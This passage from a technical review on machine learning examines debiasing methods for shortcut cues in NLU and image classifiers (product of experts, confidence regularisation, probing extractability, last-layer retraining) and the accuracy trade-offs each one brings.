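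Under confidence regularisation, the exponent is $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$. Since $0.9^{0.2} \approx 0.98$ and $0.05^{0.2} \approx 0.55$, the target is 47% for entailment and 26% for each other label. The gap is $0.47 - 0.33 = 0.14$. The next table adds the case where the main model has already reached 90% for entailment and 5% for each other label. A negative number means training lowers the score.

| Objective | Main model at 33% | Main model at 90% |
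|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Product of experts | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Debiased focal loss ($\gamma = 2$) | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| Confidence regularisation | 0.14 | −0.43 |

Confidence regularisation initially pushes the model less than product of experts does on shortcut examples, so a stronger signal from them is unlikely to explain its better accuracy on ordinary data. The methods differ more clearly once the main model has learned an example. Product of experts then barely updates the model, while confidence regularisation lowers its probability for entailment from 90% to 47%. Entailment is still the most probable label, so the prediction still counts as correct.

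Product of experts can push the main model towards a wrong answer. Suppose that 90% of training pairs like this one are entailments and 5% have each of the other labels. The loss is lowest when the product matches these shares, so the main model's probabilities should be proportional to $0.9/0.8$, $0.05/0.1$ and $0.05/0.1$, where the denominators are the bias-only model's probabilities. That gives entailment 53%. But if the bias-only model is overconfident and gives entailment 95%, the same calculation gives entailment 19% and the other labels 40% each. The main model still makes this correction at test time, when the bias-only model has been removed. Under confidence regularisation, the target for entailment would fall to 37%, with the other labels at 32% each. Entailment would stay ahead because the flattening never changes the order of the labels.

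Clark and colleagues observed this kind of compensation when they added a cue to MNLI, along with a second feature that showed when the cue was unreliable. When it was unreliable, a model trained with product of experts assigned a probability of 22.5% to the label the cue indicated, below the neutral 33%. A model trained with learned-mixin assigned it 34.5%.

### Losses on MNLI and FEVER

Utama and colleagues most directly compared how these methods affect accuracy on ordinary test data. They trained BERT five times with each method, using the same bias-only model for all of them. The challenge set for the word-overlap cue was HANS, and the one for the hypothesis-only cue was the MNLI test pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. For FEVER, where the cue is the wording of the claim, they used FEVER-Symmetric, in which the claim alone gives no clue to the label. Each cell gives accuracy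 on ordinary data and then on the challenge set.

| Dataset and cue | Standard | Learned-mixin | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, word overlap | 84.3% / 61.1% | 84.0% / 64.9% | 82.8% / 69.2% | 84.3% / 69.1% |
| MNLI, hypothesis only | 84.3% / 76.8% | 80.5% / 79.2% | 83.5% / 79.8% | 84.6% / 78.3% |
| FEVER, claim only | 85.8% / 57.9% | 83.1% / 60.4% | 83.3% / 61.7% | 86.4% / 60.5% |

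Product of experts and learned-mixin lost between 0.3 and 3.8 points of accuracy on ordinary test data, and the FEVER losses of about 2.5 points are much larger than the variation between runs. The choice of cue matters as much as the choice of method, since learned-mixin lost 0.3 points on MNLI when the targeted cue was word overlap and 3.8 when it was the content of the hypothesis. Confidence regularisation lost nothing on either dataset. It matched product of experts on HANS but gained less on the other two challenge sets. An older reweighting method based on word pairs did about as well on FEVER, with 85.5% on ordinary data and 61.7% on the challenge set.

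Part of the improvement comes from training on a teacher's probabilities, even without flattening them. Training a copy of BERT to match the unflattened probabilities, with no bias-only model, raised accuracy to 84.6% on MNLI and 64.4% on HANS. Compared with that baseline, flattening raised HANS accuracy by 4.7 points and lowered MNLI accuracy by 0.3. The MNLI drop could be chance, or it could be a small real loss that the teacher's benefit masks. Confidence regularisation also reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on MNLI from 9.0 to 5.4 points, while learned-mixin widened it to 9.9.

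Other results suggest the loss depends on details of training. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also applied product of experts to BERT on FEVER, and ordinary accuracy rose from 86.0% to 86.5%. They trained the main and bias-only models together instead of one after the other, and built the bias-only model differently, so it's unclear why their result differs from the 2.5-point loss above. When they used debiased focal loss instead, accuracy on FEVER fell by 2.9 points.

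The drop in accuracy also depends on how strong the main model is. On SNLI, debiased focal loss lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.5% to 89.6%, but lowered that of InferSent, an older and weaker sentence encoder, from 84.2% to 73.5%. A stronger model may need fewer examples to learn the task and so lose less accuracy when most of them get little weight.

### When a shortcut solves most of the training data

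On QQP, the duplicate-question dataset, every method lost accuracy on duplicate pairs. The shortcut treats word overlap as a sign of duplication, so it is right on most of these pairs. The PAWS columns give results on the challenge set, where high word overlap wrongly suggests that non-duplicates are duplicates.

| Method | QQP duplicates | QQP non-duplicates | PAWS duplicates | PAWS non-duplicates |
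|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.4% | 92.5% | 96.9% | 9.8% |
| Learned-mixin | 77.5% | 91.9% | 69.7% | 51.7% |
| Product of experts | 80.8% | 93.5% | 71.0% | 49.9% |
| Confidence regularisation | 85.0% | 91.5% | 91.0% | 19.8% |

Confidence regularisation had the smallest loss on duplicates, 3.4 points, but it also corrected far fewer of the misleading pairs than the other two methods, so it did not avoid the trade-off on this dataset.

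Utama and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. Overlap features alone were enough to classify almost 80% of the QQP training pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The bias-only model was right with more than 80% confidence on 53% of all pairs, compared with 12% in MNLI. When there are two labels and the bias-only model is 80% confident, a teacher's probability of 95% shrinks to 64%, so more than half of the training targets gave little information about the answer.

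Training on more exceptions to the shortcut helped. When Utama and colleagues added 2,500 PAWS pairs to the training set, accuracy on the remaining PAWS pairs reached 77.1% with confidence regularisation and 71.6% with standard training.

### A smaller training set or a missing cue?

Utama and colleagues attribute the loss to a smaller effective training set, as Clark and colleagues had suspected. Under product of experts, the main model learns little from the examples that the bias-only model can solve, so it learns the task from the rest. Utama and colleagues found that most of the accuracy lost on MNLI was on the examples that the bias-only model can solve. Adding the bias-only model back at test time restored accuracy on ordinary test data to BERT's level, but performance on HANS became as poor as it was without debiasing.

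This evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that the main model has stopped using a cue that usually gives the right answer. In that case, too, the errors would fall on examples where the cue is right, and adding the bias-only model back would correct them.

Clark and colleagues' experiments with planted cues help separate the two explanations. In one, they began each MNLI hypothesis with a token that matched the correct label 80% of the time. They also trained a model on data where the token was random, which shows how well the same network can do when it learns from all the examples without a useful token. The main model was a recurrent network, not BERT.

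| Training | Test data with the informative token | Test data with a random token |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.5% | 69.4% |
| Simple reweighting | 82.7% | 75.4% |
| Product of experts | 81.3% | 76.3% |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 77.7% | 76.8% |
| Standard, random token in training | 78.9% | 78.9% |

Learned-mixin with the penalty lost 8.8 points on data with the informative token. Most of that loss, about 7.5 points, came from no longer using the token, since even the model that never had a useful token scored 78.9%. The method itself caused the other 1.3 points of loss, which a smaller effective training set could explain. However, the token was a very strong cue, and the split on the original MNLI is unknown because word overlap in real sentences is harder to randomise.

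Reweighting helped little in a variant of this experiment where the token only ruled out one of the three labels. The bias-only model gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, so all the weights were nearly equal, and reweighting raised accuracy by only 2.3 points when the tokens were random, compared with 9.3 for product of experts.

Down-weighting is also wasteful if the main model wouldn't have used the shortcut on those examples anyway. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested this on validation examples from MNLI and FEVER that both BERT and a biased model classified correctly. They removed one word at a time, recorded how much each model's score for the right label changed, and compared the two patterns. Two people who judged 1,000 examples largely agreed with this measure.

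In about a third of these examples, and close to half in one FEVER setting, BERT relied on clearly different words from the biased model. On one MNLI pair, the biased model based its answer of "contradiction" mostly on the word "never" in the hypothesis, while BERT also used "worked" in the premise. For MNLI, such examples make up 18% to 20% of the whole validation set.

Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that down-weighting wastes training examples. Their experiment shows that the bias-only model poorly predicts what the main model does, but they didn't train a debiased model that keeps those examples at full weight, so how much accuracy this would recover is unknown. They also note that a main model may differ from the bias-only model because it uses a different shortcut.

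### Down-weighting without naming the cue

*Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020), by the team that proposed confidence regularisation, builds a bias-only model for cases where the shortcut is unknown. The team trained a copy of BERT on 2,000 MNLI examples for three epochs. They had found that BERT learns a planted cue very early in training, reaching 100% accuracy where the cue was right and almost 0% where it was wrong, so a model trained on so little data should rely mainly on shortcuts.

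A bias-only model that captures several cues at once down-weights more examples. Combined with product of experts, such a model lowered MNLI accuracy from 84.5% to 80.7%. A bias-only model built for word overlap gave a similar gain on HANS but left MNLI accuracy about two points higher. With the broader model, confidence regularisation lowered MNLI accuracy only to 83.9%. On FEVER, confidence regularisation and simple reweighting raised accuracy on ordinary test data from 85.6% to 87.9% and 87.2% respectively, so a broader bias-only model doesn't always reduce accuracy more than a narrower one.

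Utama and colleagues tried to recover some of the lost accuracy by gradually weakening the bias-only model's influence during training. They raised its probabilities to a power that fell from 1 to 0.8. With product of experts, this regained 1.2 of the 3.8 points lost on MNLI but lowered HANS accuracy from 68.5% to 66.8%. When they let the power fall to 0 on QQP, the model's performance on PAWS fell back to the baseline's. So a model can pick up a shortcut even late in training if the examples that contain it regain their full weight.

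Not targeting a single cue had some benefit. Accuracy rose on all four other inference datasets with the general bias-only model, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, but fell by about half a point on two of them with confidence regularisation aimed at word overlap.

### Reliance can move to a hidden cue

On UrbanCars, removing one shortcut made models rely more on another. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) looked for the same effect in down-weighting methods. They built six two-label tasks, three with number sequences and three with sentences, and planted two cues in each. The cues were independent of each other and of the property that defined the correct answer. The methods received information about only the first cue.

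Reweighting and product of experts brought reliance on that cue down from between 85% and 99% to roughly 50%, where a model's predictions no longer follow it. Reliance on the second, hidden cue changed as follows:

| Task | Standard | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two numbers | 53.4% | 59.0% | 60.3% | 58.7% |
| Compare two sums | 60.6% | 90.4% | 62.7% | 56.3% |
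| Test sums for divisibility | 68.7% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 76.0% |
| Tell synonyms from antonyms | 75.0% | 99.9% | 100% | 82.5% |
| Apply "and" and "or" | 63.7% | 90.4% | 74.6% | 62.7% |
| Resolve pronouns by common sense | 72.7% | 100% | 100% | 65.2% |

Reliance on the hidden cue rose in 15 of the 18 comparisons, and the three exceptions all involved confidence regularisation. The shift was greatest on the hardest tasks. On the divisibility and pronoun tasks, BERT never learned the intended rule and scored about 50% on data with neither cue. So once training discouraged the first shortcut, only the second was left.

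Steinmann and colleagues warned of this danger, and a test against the targeted cue can't detect it. High in-distribution accuracy doesn't rule it out either, because the hidden cue still works on data from the same distribution. A method that loses almost no accuracy on ordinary test data may therefore have replaced one shortcut with another.

Ravichander and colleagues also repeated the experiment with the first cue alone. On comparing two numbers, reweighting raised accuracy on data without the cue from 86.7% to 95.5%, and product of experts did almost as well. On applying "and" and "or", where the standard model already reached 99.9%, reweighting lowered accuracy to 90.0%, while confidence regularisation kept it at 99.6%. For divisibility and pronouns, accuracy stayed near 50%. Confidence regularisation lowered accuracy on comparing numbers to 79.6% and did worse than the other methods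 in many of their settings, which is at odds with its good results on MNLI and FEVER. Because the tasks are artificial and have only two planted cues, the results show that a model's reliance can shift from one cue to another but don't measure how often this happens in practice.

Developers who know both cues can correct for them together. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found that a model debiased only against the hypothesis cue did no better on HANS than a standard model. Combining two bias-only models in one product of experts raised HANS accuracy from 61.9% to 68.0% and accuracy on the hard MNLI pairs from 77.6% to 78.6%, while accuracy on ordinary test data fell by 0.1 points.

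### Masking the cue instead of down-weighting the example

A newer method keeps every example at full weight and penalises the model for depending on a few words. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, call it divergence-based regularisation. It works in four steps:

1. A BERT model trains in the standard way, and its gradients identify the three words in each example that most affect the score for the correct label.
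2. A small bias-only model sees only those three words. The more uneven its predicted probabilities, the higher the example's shortcut score, which runs from 0 to 1.
3. The method masks the three words with a probability equal to the shortcut score.
4. The main model trains on the original example and pays a penalty if masking changes its prediction.

The loss is

$$-\log p_c(x) + \lambda\, \text{JSD}\big(p(x_{\text{masked}}),\, p(x)\big),$$

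where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the square of the distance in Zhao and colleagues' bound, and $\lambda$ is 1.5 for MNLI and QQP and 3 for FEVER. The results were:

| Dataset and challenge set | Ordinary data: standard | Ordinary data: DBR | Challenge set: standard | Challenge set: DBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI and HANS | 84.5% | 84.5% | 62.4% | 68.6% |
| FEVER and FEVER-Symmetric | 85.6% | 86.4% | 55.1% | 59.2% |
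| QQP and PAWS | 91.0% | 90.7% | 33.5% | 41.8% |

The method lost at most 0.3 points on ordinary data. On MNLI and FEVER, this is almost the same trade-off that confidence regularisation reached five years earlier. On QQP it looks better, since the version of confidence regularisation in the same comparison lost 2.0 points of ordinary accuracy for a similar result on PAWS. Li and colleagues took several of the competing results from earlier papers and didn't report how much results varied between runs. Their ordinary MNLI data also come from different types of text than the training set, so the unchanged accuracy of 84.5% isn't strictly an in-distribution result.

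The words that most influence a prediction may be core features. In the review "The movie I saw last night is so excellent", masking "excellent" removes the word that makes the review positive. When Li and colleagues masked the three most influential words in every example, ordinary accuracy fell by 0.6 points on MNLI and 0.7 on QQP, and the gains on the challenge sets were smaller. Their shortcut score is meant to prevent this, but it may not measure shortcuts very well. The bias-only model reached 97% accuracy on held-out MNLI training examples from three words each, far more than BERT achieves on ordinary test data with the full sentences. Since the method uses the correct label to choose those words, the choice probably reveals much of the label.

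## Does a debiased model still encode the shortcut?

None of the down-weighting objectives requires a model to remove the cue from its representation. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov measured how easily a classifier can find the cue in the representation, and found that debiasing usually made this easier. This measurement is separate from the model's accuracy.

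### Probes and description length

A probe is a small classifier that tests what information a model's representations contain. Researchers freeze a trained model, use it to convert inputs into representations, and train the probe to predict some property of the inputs from the representations alone. If the probe can tell which sentence pairs have complete word overlap, the representations must contain information about overlap.

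A probe's accuracy is a poor measure of how clearly a model encodes information, because a probe with enough data can also learn arbitrary patterns. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) compares probes for parts of speech with probes for tags assigned to words at random. In one layer of ELMo, an older language model, accuracy was 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones, so judged by accuracy, the difference is modest.

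Voita and Titov propose measuring the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. By this measure, the random tags took more than five times as many bits as the real ones. Nobody actually sends anything, but the number of bits follows from an imagined procedure called online coding:

1. The sender transmits the first block of labels without using a probe. With $K$ possible labels, each costs $\log_2 K$ bits.
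2. The sender and receiver train identical probes on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses the probe to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the receiver has all the labels.

Compression compares the total with the cost of sending all $n$ labels without a probe:

$$\text{compression} = \frac{L_{\text{uniform}}}{L_{\text{online}}} = \frac{n \log_2 K}{L_{\text{online}}}.$$

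Suppose there are 1,000 sentence pairs, half of them with complete word overlap, so the uniform code takes 1,000 bits. The table shows the online code for two models:

| Labels sent | Model A: bits per label | Model A: total bits | Model B: bits per label | Model B: total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Next 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.9 | 90 |
| Next 200 | 0.2 | 40 | 0.6 | 120 |
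| Last 600 | 0.1 | 60 | 0.15 | 90 |
| **All 1,000** | | **250** | | **400** |

Compression is 4.0 for model A and 2.5 for model B. By the last block, the two probes are almost equally good, typically giving the correct label a probability of 93% for model A and 90% for model B. Model A's compression is higher mainly because its probe learned the pattern from fewer examples, and in this sense the cue is more extractable from model A.

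Another method, variational coding, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. Voita and Titov found that the two methods agree, although *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which online coding gave much tighter estimates.

### Better predictions, more extractable cues

Mendelson and Belinkov trained BERT on MNLI, SNLI and FEVER, with and without debiasing, and used linear probes to look for three cues. The negation probe detects whether the hypothesis or claim contains one of 27 negative words. The overlap probe detects whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, and the subsequence probe detects whether the hypothesis is a continuous stretch of the premise. Half the examples in each probing set have the cue, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

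They trained each model with five random seeds and used several kinds of bias-only model. Some received hand-picked features, such as the share of overlapping words. Others were either BERT trained on a small sample or TinyBERT, a much smaller network. The next table shows some of the MNLI results. Its accuracy columns cover only the HANS pairs where the relevant shortcut gives the wrong answer.

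| Model | Overlap: compression | Overlap: accuracy on counterexamples | Subsequence: compression | Subsequence: accuracy on counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | 1.4 | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pre-trained BERT | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Standard training on MNLI | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Product of experts, TinyBERT | 3.6 | 63.5% | 3.9 | 13.2% |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 53.2% | 4.3 | 18.4% |
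| Debiased focal loss, TinyBERT | 4.8 | 75.3% | 4.6 | 45.9% |
| The same, both models trained together | 4.9 | 74.0% | 4.7 | 57.6% |

All eight debiased models were more accurate on the counterexamples than the standard model, and both cues were easier to extract from each of them. For the overlap cue, compression rose from 3.2 to between 3.6 and 4.9. At the top of that range, encoding a label takes an average of 0.20 bits, down from 0.31. The probe's accuracy rose much less, from 88.8% to at most 93.6%. Standard training had already made the cues much easier to extract than they were after pre-training.

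Mendelson and Belinkov also calculated how closely compression tracked the improvement on challenge data across the debiased models:

| Cue | SNLI | MNLI | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation words | 0.757 | −0.257 | 0.289 |
| Word overlap | 0.752 | 0.358 | – |
| Subsequence | 0.672 | 0.626 | – |

Six of the seven correlations are positive, but each is based on only six to eight models. With so few, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and none does. The one correlation that is not positive, for negation on MNLI, comes from models that hardly improved on the challenge data. Their accuracy ranged from 75.6% to 77.8%, compared with 76.7% for standard training, but compression rose from 2.42 to between 2.60 and 2.85.

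Comparing each debiased model directly with the standard one gives stronger evidence. The debiased model had higher compression in 46 of the 50 comparisons across all cues and datasets, although some of the differences on FEVER are smaller than the variation between seeds.

The four exceptions come from two models trained on SNLI, one with confidence regularisation and the other with debiased focal loss. Their compression for overlap was 4.2 and 4.1, below the standard model's 4.6, and their compression for subsequences was also lower. Both were still more accurate than the standard model on the counterexamples, so a model can become more robust without the cue becoming easier to extract.

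Mendelson and Belinkov also trained models on MNLI with debiased focal loss, varying only the strength of debiasing by raising the exponent $\gamma$ from 1 to 4. Both overlap and subsequence became more extractable as $\gamma$ increased. Because the method stayed the same, this supports a causal link better than the correlations do.

Mendelson and Belinkov show that a model can make unbiased predictions even when its representations are biased. Their tables don't include accuracy on ordinary test data, so the study is not direct evidence that debiasing lowers in-distribution accuracy.

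### Why might extractability rise?

Mendelson and Belinkov didn't test a mechanism, but the debiasing objectives suggest one. Suppose there are 100 training pairs with complete overlap, of which 90 are entailments and 10 are not, and the bias-only model gives entailment a probability of 90% every time. Debiased focal loss then gives each entailment a weight of $0.1^\gamma$ and each exception a weight of $0.9^\gamma$:

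| $\gamma$ | Total weight of 90 entailments | Total weight of 10 exceptions | Entailments' share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.09 | 7.29 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.009 | 6.56 | 0.1% |

At $\gamma = 1$, the weighted data contain equal amounts of both labels. At the default of $\gamma = 2$, overlap predicts "not entailment" as strongly as it originally predicted "entailment". The model can lower its loss by detecting overlap and predicting "not entailment", and the possible reduction grows with $\gamma$. Real bias-only models are less uniform, but the pattern fits the increase that Mendelson and Belinkov observed.

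It also exposes a weakness in their measure of robustness. A model that had reversed the shortcut would do well on the counterexamples, and they don't report accuracy on the HANS pairs where overlap gives the right answer.

Confidence regularisation also encourages the model to represent the cue, because the model can match the flattened targets only if it distinguishes the examples that the bias-only model solves from the others.

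Less worryingly, the model may need the information to do the task properly. To reject "The actor paid the judge" as a consequence of "The actor was paid by the judge", it helps to notice that the words match and then check who paid whom. Mendelson and Belinkov likewise argue that greater extractability isn't necessarily bad. Their negation probe tests only whether a negative word is present, which a model may need to know to work out what the sentence means.

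They also probed the MNLI models for nine general linguistic properties, such as tense and whether the subject is singular. For eight of these, average compression was 1% to 7% higher in the debiased models than in the standard one, mostly within the variation between runs. For the overlap cue, it was 13% to 53% higher. So debiasing seems to have made the cues easier to extract without making the representation richer overall.

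### Changing the representation directly

In *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022) tried to make the cue harder to extract. Their method, debiasing contrastive learning (DCT), moves the representations of some examples closer together and others further apart.

For each example, training pulls in others that have the same label but differ most in the cue. These come from the training examples that a bias-only model gets wrong with high confidence. Training also pushes away examples with a different label, including the one that looks most similar to the bias-only model. If $z_i$ is the representation of example $i$, $P_i$ the set to pull in and $N_i$ the set to push away, the contrastive loss is roughly

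$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DCT}} = -\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{j \in P_i} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k \in N_i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_k/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes near from distant examples. Training minimises 0.9 times the ordinary classification loss plus 0.1 times this one.

Lyu and colleagues also repeated Mendelson and Belinkov's measurements for three older methods. Unlike the earlier study, theirs gives accuracy on ordinary data next to extractability:

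| Training | MNLI: overlap compression | MNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy | FEVER: negation compression | FEVER accuracy | FEVER-Symmetric accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.29 | 84.2% | 61.2% | 2.57 | 87.1% | 56.5% |
| Reweighting | 3.68 | 82.6% | 66.2% | 2.68 | 83.5% | 61.6% |
| Product of experts | 3.68 | 81.6% | 67.3% | 2.77 | 82.2% | 62.2% |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.34 | 84.2% | 64.9% | 2.82 | 85.3% | 59.7% |
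| DCT | 2.79 | 84.2% | 68.3% | 2.21 | 87.1% | 63.3% |

DCT made the cues harder to extract than standard training did, left in-distribution accuracy unchanged and gave the best results on the challenge sets. SNLI results followed the same pattern.

Lyu and colleagues argue that the older methods lose in-distribution accuracy because they change only how the model uses the cue and leave the cue in the representation. Their own table doesn't support this explanation, because confidence regularisation left the cues most extractable on both datasets, yet it lost no accuracy on MNLI and less than the other two older methods on FEVER.

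DCT's apparent lack of a trade-off also depends on the baseline. When Lyu and colleagues removed both debiasing steps, leaving ordinary contrastive learning, accuracy was 84.6% on MNLI and 63.2% on HANS. With the steps included, accuracy was 0.4 points lower on MNLI and 5.1 points higher on HANS. That gain may be somewhat overstated, because the main result uses the confidence threshold that scored best on HANS of the five they tried. The other four scored between 64.9% and 67.1%.

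Nor did DCT remove the cue. On MNLI, a probe could still detect overlap 85.4% of the time, down from 88.8%.

Deleting a cue from a finished representation can lower accuracy much more. Ravuru and Srivastava tested LEACE, which uses a projection to remove the directions linked to a cue. It lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by about 15 points, but raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 59.0% to 65.4%. The drop on MNLI fits Kumar and colleagues' finding that removing a correlated cue can also remove core features.

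Removal can also be too weak. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) examined a method for image embeddings that replaces the 100 dimensions most closely linked to a person's race, gender or age. Probes that predicted these attributes lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, because the other dimensions carried much of the same information.

*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) reports that debiasing frozen features made a linear classifier less robust on UrbanCars. Worst-group accuracy fell from 38.7% with the original features to between 3.2% and 11.3%, depending on which of three debiasing methods was used. Overall accuracy also fell.

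### Retraining only the last layer

A developer may not need to change the representation if it already contains good core features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested for such features by training a network on Waterbirds in the standard way and then replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. A network trained without any birds on mismatched backgrounds reached 38.4% on the ordinary test images and 94% on the grey ones. A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%.

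So the networks could recognise the birds, but their final layers gave too much weight to the background. Kirichenko and colleagues' remedy, deep feature reweighting, has three steps:

1. Train the whole network in the standard way.
2. Freeze the encoder and discard the final layer.
3. Train a new linear final layer on a small held-out set in which all groups are the same size.

To use more of the held-out data, they repeated the last step on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights. An L1 penalty let the new layer ignore irrelevant features. Each cell gives average and then worst-group accuracy, with the average weighted by the groups' shares of the training data:

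| Dataset | Standard training | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.1% / 74.9% | 94.2% / 92.9% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 95.3% / 46.9% | 91.3% / 88.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MNLI | 82.8% / 65.9% | 82.1% / 74.7% | 81.4% / 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 92.1% / 55.6% | 87.2% / 70.1% | 88.9% / 69.9% |

Last-layer retraining was about as robust as group DRO except on MNLI, and it needs group labels only for the held-out set. It still lowered in-distribution accuracy by 0.7 to 4.9 points. The encoder didn't change, so this loss comes from the new last layer, which makes less use of a cue that usually works and learns from far fewer examples.

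In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) asked whether robust training produces better core features. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with standard training and 90.6% with group DRO. After they retrained the last layer of both models, the accuracies were 91.1% and 90.0%, respectively. With this step, none of the robust methods they tested beat standard training by more than one or two points on any of six datasets. Most of group DRO's benefit therefore seems to come from how the final layer weights the features.

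A better encoder improved worst-group accuracy more than a robust training objective did. Across dozens of image models, those with higher in-distribution accuracy generally had higher worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining. With a larger network pre-trained on more images, Izmailov and colleagues reached worst-group accuracies of 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA.

Waterbirds is an easy case, however, because the network has already learned about birds in pre-training. An encoder pre-trained on ImageNet reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy with a new final layer, even though the encoder was never trained on Waterbirds.

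### When the frozen features are not enough

Last-layer retraining can't recover a core feature that the encoder never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images that had a simple digit in the top half, which was the spurious feature, and a harder object in the bottom half, which was the core feature. Even when the digit matched the label in every training image, a new final layer could recover the core feature if it was another digit or an item of clothing, but recovery was much poorer if it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit matched the label in 99% of images, the network learned enough about the photographs for retraining to work well.

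Retraining the final layer also made only a limited difference to ImageNet models that rely on texture. When an object's shape and texture conflicted, a standard network classified it by shape 21% of the time. Retraining the final layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34%, but training the whole network on them raised it to 81%. Retraining the final layer lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images by 11 points, compared with about 16 for training the whole network.

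A single feature may also combine the core signal with the spurious cue. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) retrained the last layer of a skin-cancer classifier. In the training images, coloured patches on the skin appeared only with benign growths, so they pasted patches onto some malignant images to create the missing group.

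| Group | Standard training | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Average | 90.1% | 87.4% |

The new layer found many more cancers but wrongly flagged 22% of benign growths without a patch, up from 6%. After retraining, accuracy on malignant images was 13 points higher with a pasted patch than without one. If the model had ignored patches, its accuracy should have been similar with and without them.

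Le and colleagues also found that some neurons the new layer still used responded to the growth when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. A linear layer can only raise or lower the weight of such a neuron, so it can't keep one response and discard the other. Their evidence is a small number of activation maps, which don't show how common these neurons are.

The results for text are mixed too. Ravuru and Srivastava found that last-layer retraining didn't help on MNLI, but on CivilComments it achieved higher worst-group accuracy than any other method they tried with BERT, including product of experts and SCER.

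*ShortcutProbe*, a variant by Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), needs no group labels. It looks for features shared by examples that have different labels but receive the same prediction, then retrains the final layer so that these features no longer predict the label. This could also suppress core features when a model confuses two classes because the classes themselves look alike.

### Can a dormant shortcut return?

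A probe shows whether a cue is present, but not whether the final layer still responds to it. *Association Restoration Test* (Lu and Ji, 2026) measured both in image classifiers. Within each class, a linear probe could read the background on Waterbirds 85.0% of the time after standard training and 84.6% on average after seven mitigation methods. For gender on CelebA, the figures were 77.6% and 77.4%. Mitigation left the cues about as readable as before in these classifiers, whereas it made them easier to read in the language models Mendelson and Belinkov studied.

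Lu and Ji tested whether the cue could still change predictions. They found the direction in the representation that separates the cue's two values within a class, tripled each test example's deviation from the class average along that direction, and passed the result to the model's final layer. The table gives worst-group accuracy before this change and the number of points it dropped afterward. SpuCoDogs contains photographs of small and large dogs, and the cue is whether the background is indoors or outdoors.

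| Training | CelebA: before | CelebA: drop | SpuCoDogs: before | SpuCoDogs: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.7% | 22.8 | 33.4% | 31.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | 81.7% | 24.5 | 86.0% | 11.4 |
| Group DRO | 82.6% | 23.7 | 85.6% | 10.8 |
| Whole network on balanced data | 80.6% | 2.7 | 77.4% | 2.2 |

On CelebA, amplifying the cue hurt models trained with last-layer retraining or group DRO about as much as it hurt models with standard training, although both methods had looked far more robust beforehand. Training the whole network on balanced data made it much less sensitive to the amplification. Making the same kind of change along random directions had almost no effect, so general disruption doesn't explain the drops.

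The test is artificial because it uses each example's true label to choose the direction, and real images may never produce such extreme representations. But it shows that two models with similar worst-group accuracy can differ in how easily the shortcut returns.

Lu and Ji then retrained the final layer of one vulnerable model on both ordinary and amplified representations. The model became much less sensitive to the amplified cue on all three datasets. On unaltered images, worst-group accuracy rose on Waterbirds and SpuCoDogs but fell from 81.8% to 50.6% on CelebA.

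## When is the loss of accuracy worth accepting, and can it be avoided?

Most mitigations correct errors on rare cases and add errors on common ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often each kind of case occurs when the model is in use. In-distribution accuracy measures performance only on the mix of cases in the training data, and a small change in that mix can change which of two models is more accurate.

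### The break-even point

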